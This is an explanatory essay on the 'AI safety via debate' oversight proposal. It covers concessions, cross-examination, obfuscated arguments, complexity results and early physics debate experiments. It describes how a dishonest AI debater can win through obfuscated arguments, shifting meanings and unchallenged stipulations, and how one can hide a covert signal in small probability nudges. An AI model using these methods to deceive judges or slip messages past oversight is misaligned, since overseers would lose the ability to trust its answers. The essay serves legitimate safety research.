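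Shah did not think this scoring helped, because an honest player might concede to a lie for fear of losing 2 points if another lie followed. Shah also argued that no scoring rule can favor honesty over lying if every argument, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge. Demski later granted in a note that the supposed benefit of the unequal scores depended on odd assumptions under which debate looked doomed anyway. Demski added that Shah no longer believed Demski's premise implies that every correct answer has a tree of decompositions.

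Shah also gave an argument that does use subclaims. It applies to questions whose correct answer has a finite tree of decompositions that a human can verify. The honest first player states the answer and the correct answers to the subquestions. The opponent must either concede or dispute one of the answers to the subquestions. The first player then does the same for the disputed subquestion, and each dispute brings the debate one level closer to a leaf, where the judge confirms the first player's answer. The honest first player wins whichever subquestions the opponent picks, so it can never do better by lying. If both players answer at the same time, the symmetry of the game gives an honest player at least an even chance of winning.

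Demski accepted this argument given its assumptions but pointed out that the opponent might refuse to pick. Suppose the honest player says that 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. When asked which of the honest player's three sums is wrong, the opponent claims not to know and instead asks the honest player to find the wrong step in the opponent's argument. If the debate moves there, the opponent can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by saying that 2 + 4 = 7, and can keep defending each false sum with another, so that the debate never reaches a leaf.

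Shah's argument therefore needs a rule that the opponent must dispute one of the claimant's own subclaims or concede. Demski noted that the 2019 OpenAI rules didn't include this requirement, so a malicious debater who got to choose the dispute could always pick one about its own endless argument. Shah agreed and suggested following both players' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

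A limit on the number of rounds stops endless arguments, but it also cuts off honest ones that need more levels than the limit allows. Demski had raised another problem in July, which is that a debater who knows no rounds remain can say something indefensible without fear of a challenge. He suggested ending debates at random moments. Christiano answered that when no rounds are left, the judge should accept "X because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident.

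## What do concessions and stipulated subclaims settle?

A debate can go to the judge before it reaches a leaf if the debaters stop disagreeing. One may accept the other's objection, or neither may object to a subclaim. The judge then has to decide how much to rely on untested statements.

### Cede or challenge

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020, a debater could either cede an objection, which added it to the debater's own argument, or challenge it. A challenged objection could become the subject of the next round, which could decide the whole debate.

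Say a claimant argues that a footbridge is safe to reopen, and the challenger objects that one handrail is loose. If the handrail is loose, the claimant should cede. The argument then becomes "the bridge is safe, though one handrail is loose", and the claimant can still win. A claimant who challenges the objection instead may lose the whole debate. But if the objection is that the foundations have cracked, ceding would leave the claimant with an argument that contains its own refutation, so a lying claimant has to challenge the objection and hope to win the next round.

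### The subclaims that nobody disputes

A challenger who disputes one subclaim in effect stipulates the others, so both sides treat them as true for the rest of the debate. In the prime example, the challenger disputes "5 primes up to 10" but not "4 primes from 11 to 20". Once both sides accept the 4, there are nine primes up to 20 if and only if there are five up to 10, so the smaller dispute decides the larger one. The challenger loses nothing by accepting the 4, because that count is correct.

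However, a stipulated subclaim has not been checked and may be false. Suppose the claimant had instead split the nine into 6 primes up to 10 and 3 from 11 to 20. Both counts are wrong. The challenger disputes the 6, shows that the right number is 4, and wins, so the debate correctly rejects the claim of nine. But the 3 stays in the record unexamined, and a reader who added it to the corrected 4 would wrongly conclude that there are seven primes up to 20.

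The false stipulation doesn't hurt the challenger here because the other subclaims drop out of the debate. It could hurt the challenger under rules that let the claimant build on it. If a bridge has both a rotten deck and cracked foundations, a challenger who disputes only the deck has stipulated that the foundations are sound. The claimant might then argue that a gap in the deck can't come from shifting ground and must be harmless.

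Beth Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that a debate transcript need not convince a judge the way an explanation does, and that it supports the answer only on the assumption that all the unchallenged statements were correct.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relies on silence even more after training. The two systems still debate a user's question, but no human judges the result, and the user trusts the claimant's answer unless the challenger points out a flaw. The challenger's silence then counts as stipulating the entire answer, and it supports that answer only as far as the challenger is able and willing to object.

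### What the judge may assume

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Under this assumption, if both debaters accept a claim, the judge can treat it as true, because an honest debater would accept a false claim only by mistake. A debater caught lying should lose, so the judge can look for evidence of a lie, which is often much easier than weighing two long arguments against each other.

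The inference fails when both debaters lie. Suppose the bridge has cracked foundations and a sound deck. One debater says the bridge is safe. The other says it is unsafe because thieves have taken the bolts from the deck, but agrees that the foundations are sound. The judge accepts the false statement about the foundations, finds the bolts in place, and reopens the bridge.

The team thought that such errors would not change the best strategy. Suppose an honest debater beats any liar more than half the time. When two liars debate, at least one of them wins no more than half the time and would do better by switching to honesty. So two debaters who play as well as possible will not both lie, however the judge decides debates between liars.

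But that argument describes the end of training, and debaters may start far from it. If a system tells ten lies per debate, the judge's verdicts may reward it for becoming completely honest but not for cutting the lies to five. The team worried that this would make honesty hard to learn. One reader of their writeup replied that the debater who lies more often should usually be caught first. For example, if 10% of one debater's statements and 20% of the other's are detectable lies, the second debater is the one lying in 69% of the rounds where exactly one of them lies. This rewards debaters for lying less, but the reader noted that it depends on how much judges care about lies that are irrelevant to the question.

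Agreement is also weaker evidence when the debaters are copies of one system, as they usually are in these proposals. Abram Demski, who started the July 2020 discussion, pointed out that two copies may give the same answer early in training, even a wrong one, simply because they are the same network. Letting one debater answer first avoids identical answers, but the first debater can then take the best answer and leave the second with a worse one. A judge who knows the order has a reason to favour the first debater before reading any arguments, so Demski suggested hiding the order.

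### A debater with little to lose

Debaters can also cede objections for tactical reasons. Under the 2020 rules, if debaters ceded every objection while rounds remained, the judge had to assume that each ceded objection would probably have succeeded in a further debate, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection that would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was the wrong inference.

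In their counterexample, a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, even one that is probably wrong. Suppose the objection would succeed 30% of the time if it became the subject of the next round. The honest debater would then win 70% of the time by challenging it. If ceding it leaves the honest debater with an 80% chance of winning, the honest debater will cede. The judge then assumes that the objection is probably valid, although it would have failed in 70% of debates, and the dishonest debater's chance of winning rises from 10% to 20%.

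More generally, let *q* be the chance that the objection succeeds in a further round, and *c* the honest debater's chance of winning after ceding it. Ceding is the better choice when *c* is greater than 1 − *q*. If *c* is 80%, the judge can infer from a concession only that the objection had more than a 20% chance of succeeding.

*c* depends on what the judge infers from a concession. If the judge treats it as strong evidence for the objection, *c* might fall to 60%. The honest debater would then challenge this objection and concede only those with more than a 40% chance of succeeding. If the judge treats a concession as a formality, conceding barely lowers *c*, and debaters will concede even very weak objections. The team had not worked out how judges should update when the debaters' choices depend on that update.

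Silence raises the same difficulty. In the July discussion, Christiano said that when nobody has challenged a statement, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in the remaining rounds. But even after training, the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a longer debate. If no rounds remain, the judge can't infer anything from silence. Once the team began penalizing debaters for choosing the next branch, silence could also mean that an objection wasn't worth the penalty.

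The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a stricter approach, in which the judge should reach a confident verdict only after receiving a fully satisfactory reason to believe an answer. If one debater has clearly answered all of the other's points but hasn't given such a reason, the judge may stay at 50–50. This guards against a debater winning just because the opponent raised no further objections. It also gives up some of the efficiency that debate is supposed to provide, because a debater now has to establish an answer as well as respond to objections.

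### Two claims that cannot both be true

A debater can also accept a subclaim purely for the sake of argument. This happens under a rule that Barnes and Christiano called conditioning, in which each answer is given on the assumption that the claimant's earlier answers were right.

Suppose a claimant says that a letter reached Anna on Tuesday. The claimant argues that (A) the sender caught Monday's collection and (B) the post office delivered Monday's letters the next day. The challenger knows that Anna got no letter on Tuesday, so A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know whether the sender or the post office was late.

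The challenger should answer 50% for A, then 0% for B given A. Multiplying these gives a 0% chance that both are true, which is what the challenger believes. The challenger can give the second answer without conceding A, because it means only that if the sender did catch the collection, the post office must have been late.

If the challenger instead answered 50% for each claim separately, this knowledge would be lost. A judge who treated the two claims as independent would reach these probabilities:

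| What happened | What the challenger believes | Separate 50% answers |
|---|---|---|
| sender on time, post on time | 0% | 25% |
| sender on time, post late | 50% | 25% |
| sender late, post on time | 50% | 25% |
| sender late, post late | 0% | 25% |

The judge would think the letter had a one in four chance of having arrived on Tuesday. Somebody who knew nothing about the letter could have given the same two answers. These answers also do worse under the logarithmic scoring that Barnes and Christiano used. If A turns out to be true and B false, the challenger loses about 0.69 points by answering 50% for B, and none by answering 0%.

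The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose a challenger knows that exactly one of ten steps is wrong and suspects them all equally. If it rates each step separately, it gives each a 90% chance of being right, and multiplying these gives the argument a 35% chance. If it rates each step assuming the earlier ones are right, its answers are 9/10, then 8/9, then 7/8, and so on down to 1/2 and finally 0, because if the first nine steps are right, the tenth must be wrong. These multiply to zero, so the judge learns that the argument fails.

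### Accepting a sentence without fixing its meaning

When a debater accepts a subclaim, they agree to its wording, and the other side may later give that wording a different meaning. In the iceberg debate, the liar switched between two meanings of the subclaim that displacement increases. It was true under one meaning but supported the conclusion only under the other.

Barnes and colleagues found too many meanings in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" for a single clarifying question to resolve. It might mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that the ice displaces through its weight. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the actual downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. "Displacement" might also include displaced air. A debater had 250 characters for a claim and its supporting argument,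 which was not enough to rule out every unintended meaning.

The judge couldn't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters inevitably produced it too. An honest debater could point out that the opponent had changed the meaning of a phrase during the debate. This worked only sometimes, and the team expected it to work less well with concepts harder than volume.

### Questioning an earlier copy

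Under cross-examination, the team's remedy for shifting meanings, a statement means whatever a copy of its author, saved at the time, says it means.

Barnes told Filan that the original idea was to make debaters list every claim they might need and then use only those claims. This was hopeless because the list would have to cover every direction the debate might take. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning a saved copy of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. The copy serves the same purpose as the list without anyone having to write it.

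Questions and answers could each be up to 200 characters long. The exchange took place outside the main debate, so the judge didn't have to read all of it. A debater could ask the copy the same question about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. If a liar's copy gave one meaning 70% of the time and another 30%, ten attempts would produce a contradiction about 97% of the time, so the liar does better to settle on one meaning.

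Repeated questioning can also hurt an honest debater. A debater who misunderstands a question 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once when asked ten times, and the opponent is free to show the judge only that answer.

The method works best if the challenger can predict what the copy will say before choosing which part to dispute. Barnes expected this to be possible because the debaters would be copies of the same model, with access to each other's internal activity. Human debaters lack this access. In the team version proposed for them, the opponent and the opponent's less informed teammate would both answer the question. The questioner's teammate would then try to guess who gave which answer, and a correct guess would win the debate. A reader objected that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team that expected to lose would demand this test.

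Cross-examination also lets debaters establish in advance which claims both sides accept. Each can ask the other whether a claim is true, and the judge can treat the claims they both accept as true for the rest of the debate. If a debater avoids the question, perhaps by saying that it is badly framed, the opponent can show the judge this answer if the debater later relies on the claim. As with a concession, the judge can trust these claims only if at least one debater is honest and well informed.

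The team also worried about what debaters would learn from such a game. A liar wants to be unpredictable to the opponent but must give the same answers as its own saved copies. The writeup compares this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, and teammates lose if their moves differ. Teammates can coordinate by being predictable, but then the other team can predict them, and if they choose at random they often fail to match. The team suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither team would want to change, and that training on it might be unstable.

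Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed for dealing with hard-to-find flaws, drops both counterarguments and cross-examination. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, lists bringing them back as an open problem.

### One choice instead of twenty

Cross-examination can also make a debate much shorter. Without it, checking a million-step computation by repeated halving takes about twenty rounds, and the judge has to check a full description of the machine's memory in each round.

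In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version with cross-examination, the claimant writes out all million steps at once. The challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge rules on that step after reading only it and the earlier results it depends on.

If the computation takes *T* steps, each honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which is little more than it takes to run the computation once. The judge's time grows only with log *T* and the length of a single question to a human. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. If the system drafted long contracts, a person would see the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

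The challenger now chooses once among a million steps instead of choosing twenty times between two halves. This is no easier, because the challenger still has to know which step is wrong.

### Steps that involve chance

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use cross-examination for random processes, in which a claimant could otherwise report a thousand heads in a row as a typical result. At each uncertain step, the claimant states a probability, and each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as one copy answers at random, so a liar can't steer it. This number decides what happens at that step, and the challenger accepts the step or stops the debate there.

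In the paper's example, a claimant reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn excludes one study. The claimant says there is a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the challenger stops the debate there, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

"Close enough" depends on a number *K*, defined so that if every judgement is off by at most one percentage point, the final probability shifts by less than *K* points. With *K* = 1, the formulas in the proof allow an error of 1/600 and require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but nobody could collect that many for every debate, so a practical version would have to accept much weaker guarantees.

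A claimant could also use any such tolerance to convey a message without being challenged, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but the claimant also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The claimant nudges every stated probability up if neglect was to blame and down if it wasn't. Each nudge is too small for the challenger to dispute, and the verdict hardly changes, but over many steps the nudges add up to a signal.

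For *K* = 1, Holland and colleagues prove that nudges below about 0.04 percentage points are safe for the claimant. The information these nudges reveal grows with the number of steps times the square of the nudge, so conveying a substantial part of the message would take on the order of six million uncertain steps. The leak is therefore a concern mainly for very long computations or looser tolerances.

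Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger object to the average error over a window of recent steps, because honest errors tend to cancel out while deliberate nudges in one direction do not. Under their rules, a claimant who nudges by more than the window allows wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest claimant with a correct answer still wins at least three in five. To catch nudges at the limit of 0.04 points, the window would have to cover 256 steps, and the judge would have to check all 256 instead of one.

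### Harder problems, but unlimited debaters

Theorists describe the power of a debate protocol by the class of problems it can settle. Without cross-examination, that class is PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes. Such debates can't go beyond PSPACE because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could try every possible debate, one after another, and work out who should win.

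With cross-examination, the class grows to NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. These solutions may be exponentially long, too long for any judge to read. But the claimant's copies can answer questions about any part of a solution, and the judge needs to see only a few of their answers.

Being able to question a copy of the claimant from the beginning of the debate helps the challenger because it removes ambiguity. Suppose a machine's memory is too large to write out for the judge, so the claimant can only describe its contents vaguely. In the first round, the challenger can still ask about one well-chosen bit of the halfway state and see which half of the computation the answer makes false. After two rounds, the descriptions of the start, middle and end may all be vague, each with exponentially many interpretations, and the challenger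 can't find the error with any feasible number of questions. But if the copy would answer consistently about every bit at every moment, the challenger can proceed as if the claimant had written everything down. If the claimant later contradicts one of those answers, the challenger can question the copy and show the judge the contradiction.

Both results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real systems to have it, but they hoped clever internal representations would let those systems handle arguments too long for any person to read. By December 2020 they thought this hope was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These have proofs short enough to write out and check in a feasible time, with the help of some random choices.

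The 2023 protocols have this limit. They guarantee that an honest debater with feasible computing power can defeat an opponent with unlimited computing power, but only when a person could in principle read and check the complete record of the computation.

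## What must the challenger know?

If a claim is false and its split is sound, an honest challenger always has a false subclaim to attack. Winning the debate takes more than that. There are four things a challenger might know:

1. that the claim is false
2. that the argument for it contains a flaw
3. where the flaw is
4. how to show the flaw to the judge

A challenger who knows that the claim is false can infer that the argument has a flaw, because the proof guarantees one. But the proof doesn't help the challenger find the flaw or explain it to the judge, and a challenger who can't do both will lose.

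Barnes and colleagues describe a practice debate about water squirting from two pipes, in which Beth Barnes played both sides. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both pipes squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This suggested that one of the pipes had higher pressure, which should make its water go farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but couldn't say which step failed.

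The perpetual motion argument is short and might have persuaded a judge by itself. The team didn't want to rely on it because the judge would have had to weigh one whole argument against another.

A challenger can know even less than Barnes did. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies (loose coiled springs) because videos clearly showed what the spring did, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. Someone who has seen the videos knows which answer is wrong but can say very little about an argument for that answer.

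Barnes and Christiano called the dishonest debater's argument in such cases an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are bad. A small number of bad steps make the argument invalid, and it has too many steps to check one by one. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### A number with no findable factor

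The standard example is about prime numbers. Suppose a claimant says that 8,633 is prime. A challenger can refute this without knowing that 8,633 is 89 × 97. If *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>8632</sup> by 8,633 leaves 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime. The calculation takes only thirteen squarings and five doublings, and it doesn't reveal the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this check.

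The claimant now has to support the false claim. A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. So the claimant splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into four intervals and asserts that 8,633 has no factor

- from 2 to 23,
- from 24 to 46,
- from 47 to 69, or
- from 70 to 92.

Only the last subclaim is false. If the challenger picks it, the claimant splits that interval again, and the debate continues until a single number is left. Each correct pick narrows down where the factor is, so a challenger who could always pick correctly could factor the original number.

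The challenger can easily do that for 8,633 by trying every candidate. Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The remainder test takes about two thousand squarings, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, there is no known efficient algorithm for finding a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this. The debaters would have to halve the range of possible factors about a thousand times, and the challenger would not know which half to choose each time.

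The claimant doesn't know the factors either, and doesn't need to, because anyone can write "there is no factor in this interval" without knowing what is in the interval.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, describes the general idea behind recursive debate. A trained AI system may be able to answer in one step a question that would take a person many, and recursive debate is meant to take advantage of this. Suppose an argument has a thousand such steps, and justifying each of them to a person would take another thousand. Writing out every justification would take a million steps. If the challenger can name one doubtful step and the claimant expands only that one, the claimant writes two thousand.

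But the claimant can also assert answers to questions that the system can't answer. If all thousand answers are guesses and exactly one is wrong, neither debater can tell which. The challenger would have to expand every step to find it, which brings the total back to a million steps.

### A liar who needs no hard problem

Barnes and Christiano constructed a formal-logic argument with one false leaf among four. It needs only facts that the challenger is unsure about, not a problem as hard as factoring, so obfuscation may not be rare outside cryptography.

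The claimant repeats one move throughout the argument. To support any statement S, the claimant picks a statement B that has even odds of being true and asserts "B implies S" and "if B implies S, then S". If S is true, both subclaims are true. If S is false, exactly one is false. It is the first if B is true and the second if B is false. The claimant got the four leaves by using this move on each of the opening subclaims, "A" and "A implies F", and can use it again on the leaves.

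Suppose A is false and B is true, so "B implies A" is the only false leaf of the four. The claimant can support it with a new statement D, which is equally likely to be true or false, by asserting "D implies (B implies A)" and "if D implies (B implies A), then B implies A". The first assertion is false if D is true, and the second is false if D is false. The other three leaves are true, so the same move splits each of them into two true statements.

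The claimant can do all this without knowing whether A, B or D is true, but the challenger needs to know one such fact at every level. A challenger who is right about these facts 90% of the time will reach the false leaf in only 35% of ten-level debates. Reaching it in more than half would require being right over 93% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano also gave a looser recipe for ordinary questions. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that anyone allowed to assume it could defend the answer with it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false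 assumptions that make the wrong answer easy to defend.

### An error spread over both halves

In a counting example from Barnes and colleagues, the challenger can't win even though both halves of the liar's first split are likely to be false.

Two debaters are counting how many numbers in a long range have some property. They can count exactly within small blocks, but can only estimate the count for anything larger. They also happen to know the exact total for the whole range, say 1,000. One debater, the liar, claims it is 1,016.

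The liar estimates 497 for the first half and 505 for the second. These add up to 1,002, which is 14 short of the claimed total, so the liar adds 7 to each and asserts counts of 504 and 512. The estimates are right on average, so each asserted count is on average 8 too high.

The challenger can dispute either count, but has only the same rough estimate to check it against, and the judge can't count half the range. So the liar splits the chosen half in the same way. The excess shrinks from 16 to about 8, 4, 2 and 1 as the intervals get smaller. After that, most of the intervals the debate might reach have exactly the right count.

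Suppose ten halvings divide the range into 1,024 blocks, and the sixteen errors are all in different blocks. A challenger who guesses at each halving reaches a block with an error in one debate out of 64, on average. With twenty halvings, it's one in 65,536. Each guess leaves behind about half of the remaining errors, so a guessing challenger will probably find none once the number of rounds is well above the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors (here, 4).

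The liar doesn't need a better estimate than the challenger's. The lie is built around an estimate they share, so that estimate gives the challenger no clue about where the errors are.

### The odds of a blind pick

An argument that rests on a hundred independent subclaims, each 99% likely to be true, has only a 37% chance of being free of errors, so a challenger would be right to doubt it. But whichever subclaim the challenger picks has only a 1% chance of being false, so the challenger would lose 99 debates out of 100.

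More generally, let δ be the probability that a claim is false, and suppose a sound split divides it into *q* subclaims. Whenever the claim is false, at least one subclaim is false, so the subclaims' probabilities of being false add up to at least δ, and the largest is at least δ/*q*. This holds whether or not the subclaims are independent. If a challenger is certain that a 40-clause contract is unlawful but has no idea which clause makes it unlawful, the best pick has a 1 in 40 chance of being right.

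If each of *d* levels has *q* subclaims, exactly one of them false, a challenger who picks at random reaches the false leaf with probability *q*<sup>−*d*</sup>. With two subclaims per level and ten levels, that is 1 in 1,024.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that lying still earns slightly less reward than honesty on average, because the challenger occasionally finds the false leaf by luck, but developers would have to run about *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to see this happen once. In the case with odds of 1 in 1,024, 710 debates give only an even chance of catching the liar at least once. Whenever the challenger misses the false leaf, training rewards the liar and penalizes the honest challenger.

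These figures are for arguments with one false subclaim in each split. A random pick does much better against a false majority claim with a wide margin, because such a claim needs many false subclaims.

Li and colleagues note that finding the flawed subclaims can take far more computation than writing them. The 2018 proof avoided this problem only by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

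### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem several years before Barnes and Christiano wrote about it. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people could often construct such arguments in plain English, about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*.

The OpenAI team originally planned a statistical study. Debaters would take turns making statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The team would compare these judges' accuracy with that of judges who saw only the question and judges who read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

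The team gave up this plan partly because the workers rushed and partly because debates kept failing even with better judges who could talk to the debaters. Instead, it set its target of more than 90% correct verdicts in ten minutes. If honesty had a real advantage, it should be large enough to see without a statistical comparison, and checking for it that way would be much quicker.

The debaters knew more physics than the judges. The team looked for questions that careful judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with one clear answer but no single decisive argument for it. For later debates, it hired judges through another online service, Positly, and accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who could have solved the puzzles themselves. Debaters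 could ask a person who didn't see the debate about a puzzle's wording, so that debates didn't turn into disputes about what the puzzle meant.

Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for wrong answers to three of the puzzles, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws other than checking every node. At the early splits, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, someone could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

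One reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater gave every component the same probability of being wrong. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would do the same. The debater knew enough physics to reject the answer, but this knowledge didn't help it locate the error in the argument.

However, the team measured very little of this. Neither of its two writeups reports how often judges reached the right verdict or how often honest debaters failed to find a flaw. Barnes told Filan on the AXRP podcast that they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this in general. The team had written a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them". When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically".

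The examples show that people who understood a puzzle well could write an argument for the wrong answer that they themselves found hard to fault. A better physicist might have seen the mistake at once, because whether an argument is obfuscated depends on who is looking for the flaw. But the team suspected that people aren't naturally very good at writing such arguments and that AI models might be better.

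### Why an honest argument can look the same

A judge might try to deal with obfuscated arguments by adopting a rule about flaws that nobody can locate. Ignoring such flaws gives up soundness, because a liar can then win with any obfuscated argument. Counting them against the claimant gives up completeness, because a lying challenger can then defeat any long argument, even a correct one, by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

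Spot checks don't help the judge much. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves and the judge checks ten of them at random. All ten will be true if the argument is sound, but they will also all be true 99% of the time if it has one false leaf. A judge who began at even odds between these two cases would think the argument 50.2% likely to be sound after ten clean checks.

So the judge would need some other way to recognise an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano considered two distinguishing features, but honest arguments can have both. The first was that obfuscated arguments don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. But an honest expert often reaches a conclusion through shortcuts and trained intuition, and then has to build a different, longer argument for a layperson. The second was that obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one of many steps fails. The honest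 trees for the physics puzzles had the same weakness, and two of them had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree filled in.

In the RSA-2048 example, the judge probably could tell the two sides apart. The honest debater cites a test result as evidence that the number has factors, and supports this with a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the test reliable. The liar can reply, "one of those two steps is wrong, but I don't know which", which is what the honest debater says about the liar's intervals. But the proof is fairly short, and the honest debater can explain that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas the failure to find a factor is no evidence that none exists.

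Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to defeat debate. The difficulty arises when the honest debater can't convince the judge that any existing flaw would have been found. That claim may be false, or the debater may not know whether it is true. The debater may also know from long experience that it is true but be unable to put that experience into an argument. As an example, Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find it suspicious if somebody had analysed the forces when an argument about energy would usually be simpler, but in a debate about quantum physics she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable.

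Honest claimants can lack this kind of knowledge too. Suppose an AI system relies on a rule of thumb because it worked across a huge set of training examples. In a debate, the system could claim that the rule worked on both the first half of the examples and the second, and invite the challenger to dispute either claim. But an efficient system won't have recorded how the rule did on each example. Neither debater could then say which half to look at, even though the claim is true and the system has good reason to believe it.

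Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that justifies this confidence to a layperson. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of this kind.

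### Objections and replies

One reader of the December 2020 post proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, in language the judge can follow. The honest debater could then quote any contradiction or unsupported statement in the liar's text. The reply was that this works and is close to how one would probably run debate in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write down in full, which the team had hoped to avoid.

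Another suggestion was to debate the argument itself. An honest debater who can see that it is obfuscated should say so and defend that claim. The team considered this the obvious next step but doubted that it would always work. The debater's reason might be that, after solving many physics problems, they find this way of setting up a problem messy and another cleaner. A judge who hasn't solved those problems can't check that, and debate is poorly suited to knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many examples.

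A third reader thought that most real bad arguments are of a different kind, because people argue most about questions on which they hold rival, nearly consistent worldviews. A believer who is asked who made God replies that God is eternal and nobody made him, and has other beliefs that support this. Comparing the two sides' arguments step by step would then never bring them to agree. This fairly describes many public disputes, but debate only needs the judge to decide correctly, not the debaters to agree. The objection is stronger if the judge shares the worldview that makes a false step look sound, because the challenger may then know exactly where the flaw is and still be unable to show it.

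*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that a challenger who can't find the flaw might show that the claimant is bluffing. In the factoring case, the challenger secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of the claimant whether the product has a factor in some interval. The challenger knows the answer and can expose a copy that pretends to know it too. A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that this answer would count against the claimant only if the test question were known to be about as hard as the original ones, and that nobody had a plausible way to make this precise. The post also describes problems for which no feasible method can produce a test question together with its answer.

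A more hopeful commenter on the same post suggested that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct, because the liar has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with factors but may often be difficult elsewhere. The commenter proposed trying to write an obfuscated argument against the correctness of a primality test, to see whether something prevents it.

The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. For example, when a user asks for the best of something, the claimant may offer the best answer found so far while knowing that more work would find a better one. A challenger with more computing time can usually refute the claim by finding that better answer. Factoring is different because there is almost no partial progress between having no idea and having a factor, so a moderate amount of extra work doesn't help the challenger. A general solution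 would have to show that problems with gaps this wide always have some additional structure that a debate protocol can exploit.

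## When can the challenger be relied on to find the flaw?

An honest challenger can find the flaw in any false argument if it can work out the correct answer to every subclaim and compare them with the claimant's answers. Theorists have described three settings where this is possible, though each has a drawback. The challenger may have unlimited computing power, it may be able to redo the claimant's work, or the claimant may have to write out every step of the argument.

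### Debaters with unlimited computing power

"AI safety via debate" (2018) assumes that both debaters can do any amount of computation. If the claimant falsely says that a 617-digit number has no factor in any of four intervals, the challenger can try every candidate and dispute the claim about an interval that contains a factor. Obfuscated arguments can't arise under this assumption, because no flaw is too hard for the challenger to find.

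Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this assumption can make a useless protocol look good. The honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real language model could do.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives an example. A researcher has two AI models that predict how proteins interact and wants the more accurate one, but checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. Two powerful systems offer help, and at least one is honest. To choose fair test cases, the researcher needs to know how many inputs the models disagree on. One system states the total and the count for each half of the inputs, and the other picks a half whose count it disputes. They repeat this within the chosen half until one input is left, much as in the prime-counting game. The whole protocol needs only one experiment.

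An honest system with no prior knowledge of the models has to check every input. If each input has 100 binary digits, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs. A machine that checked a billion billion inputs per second would need about 40,000 years.

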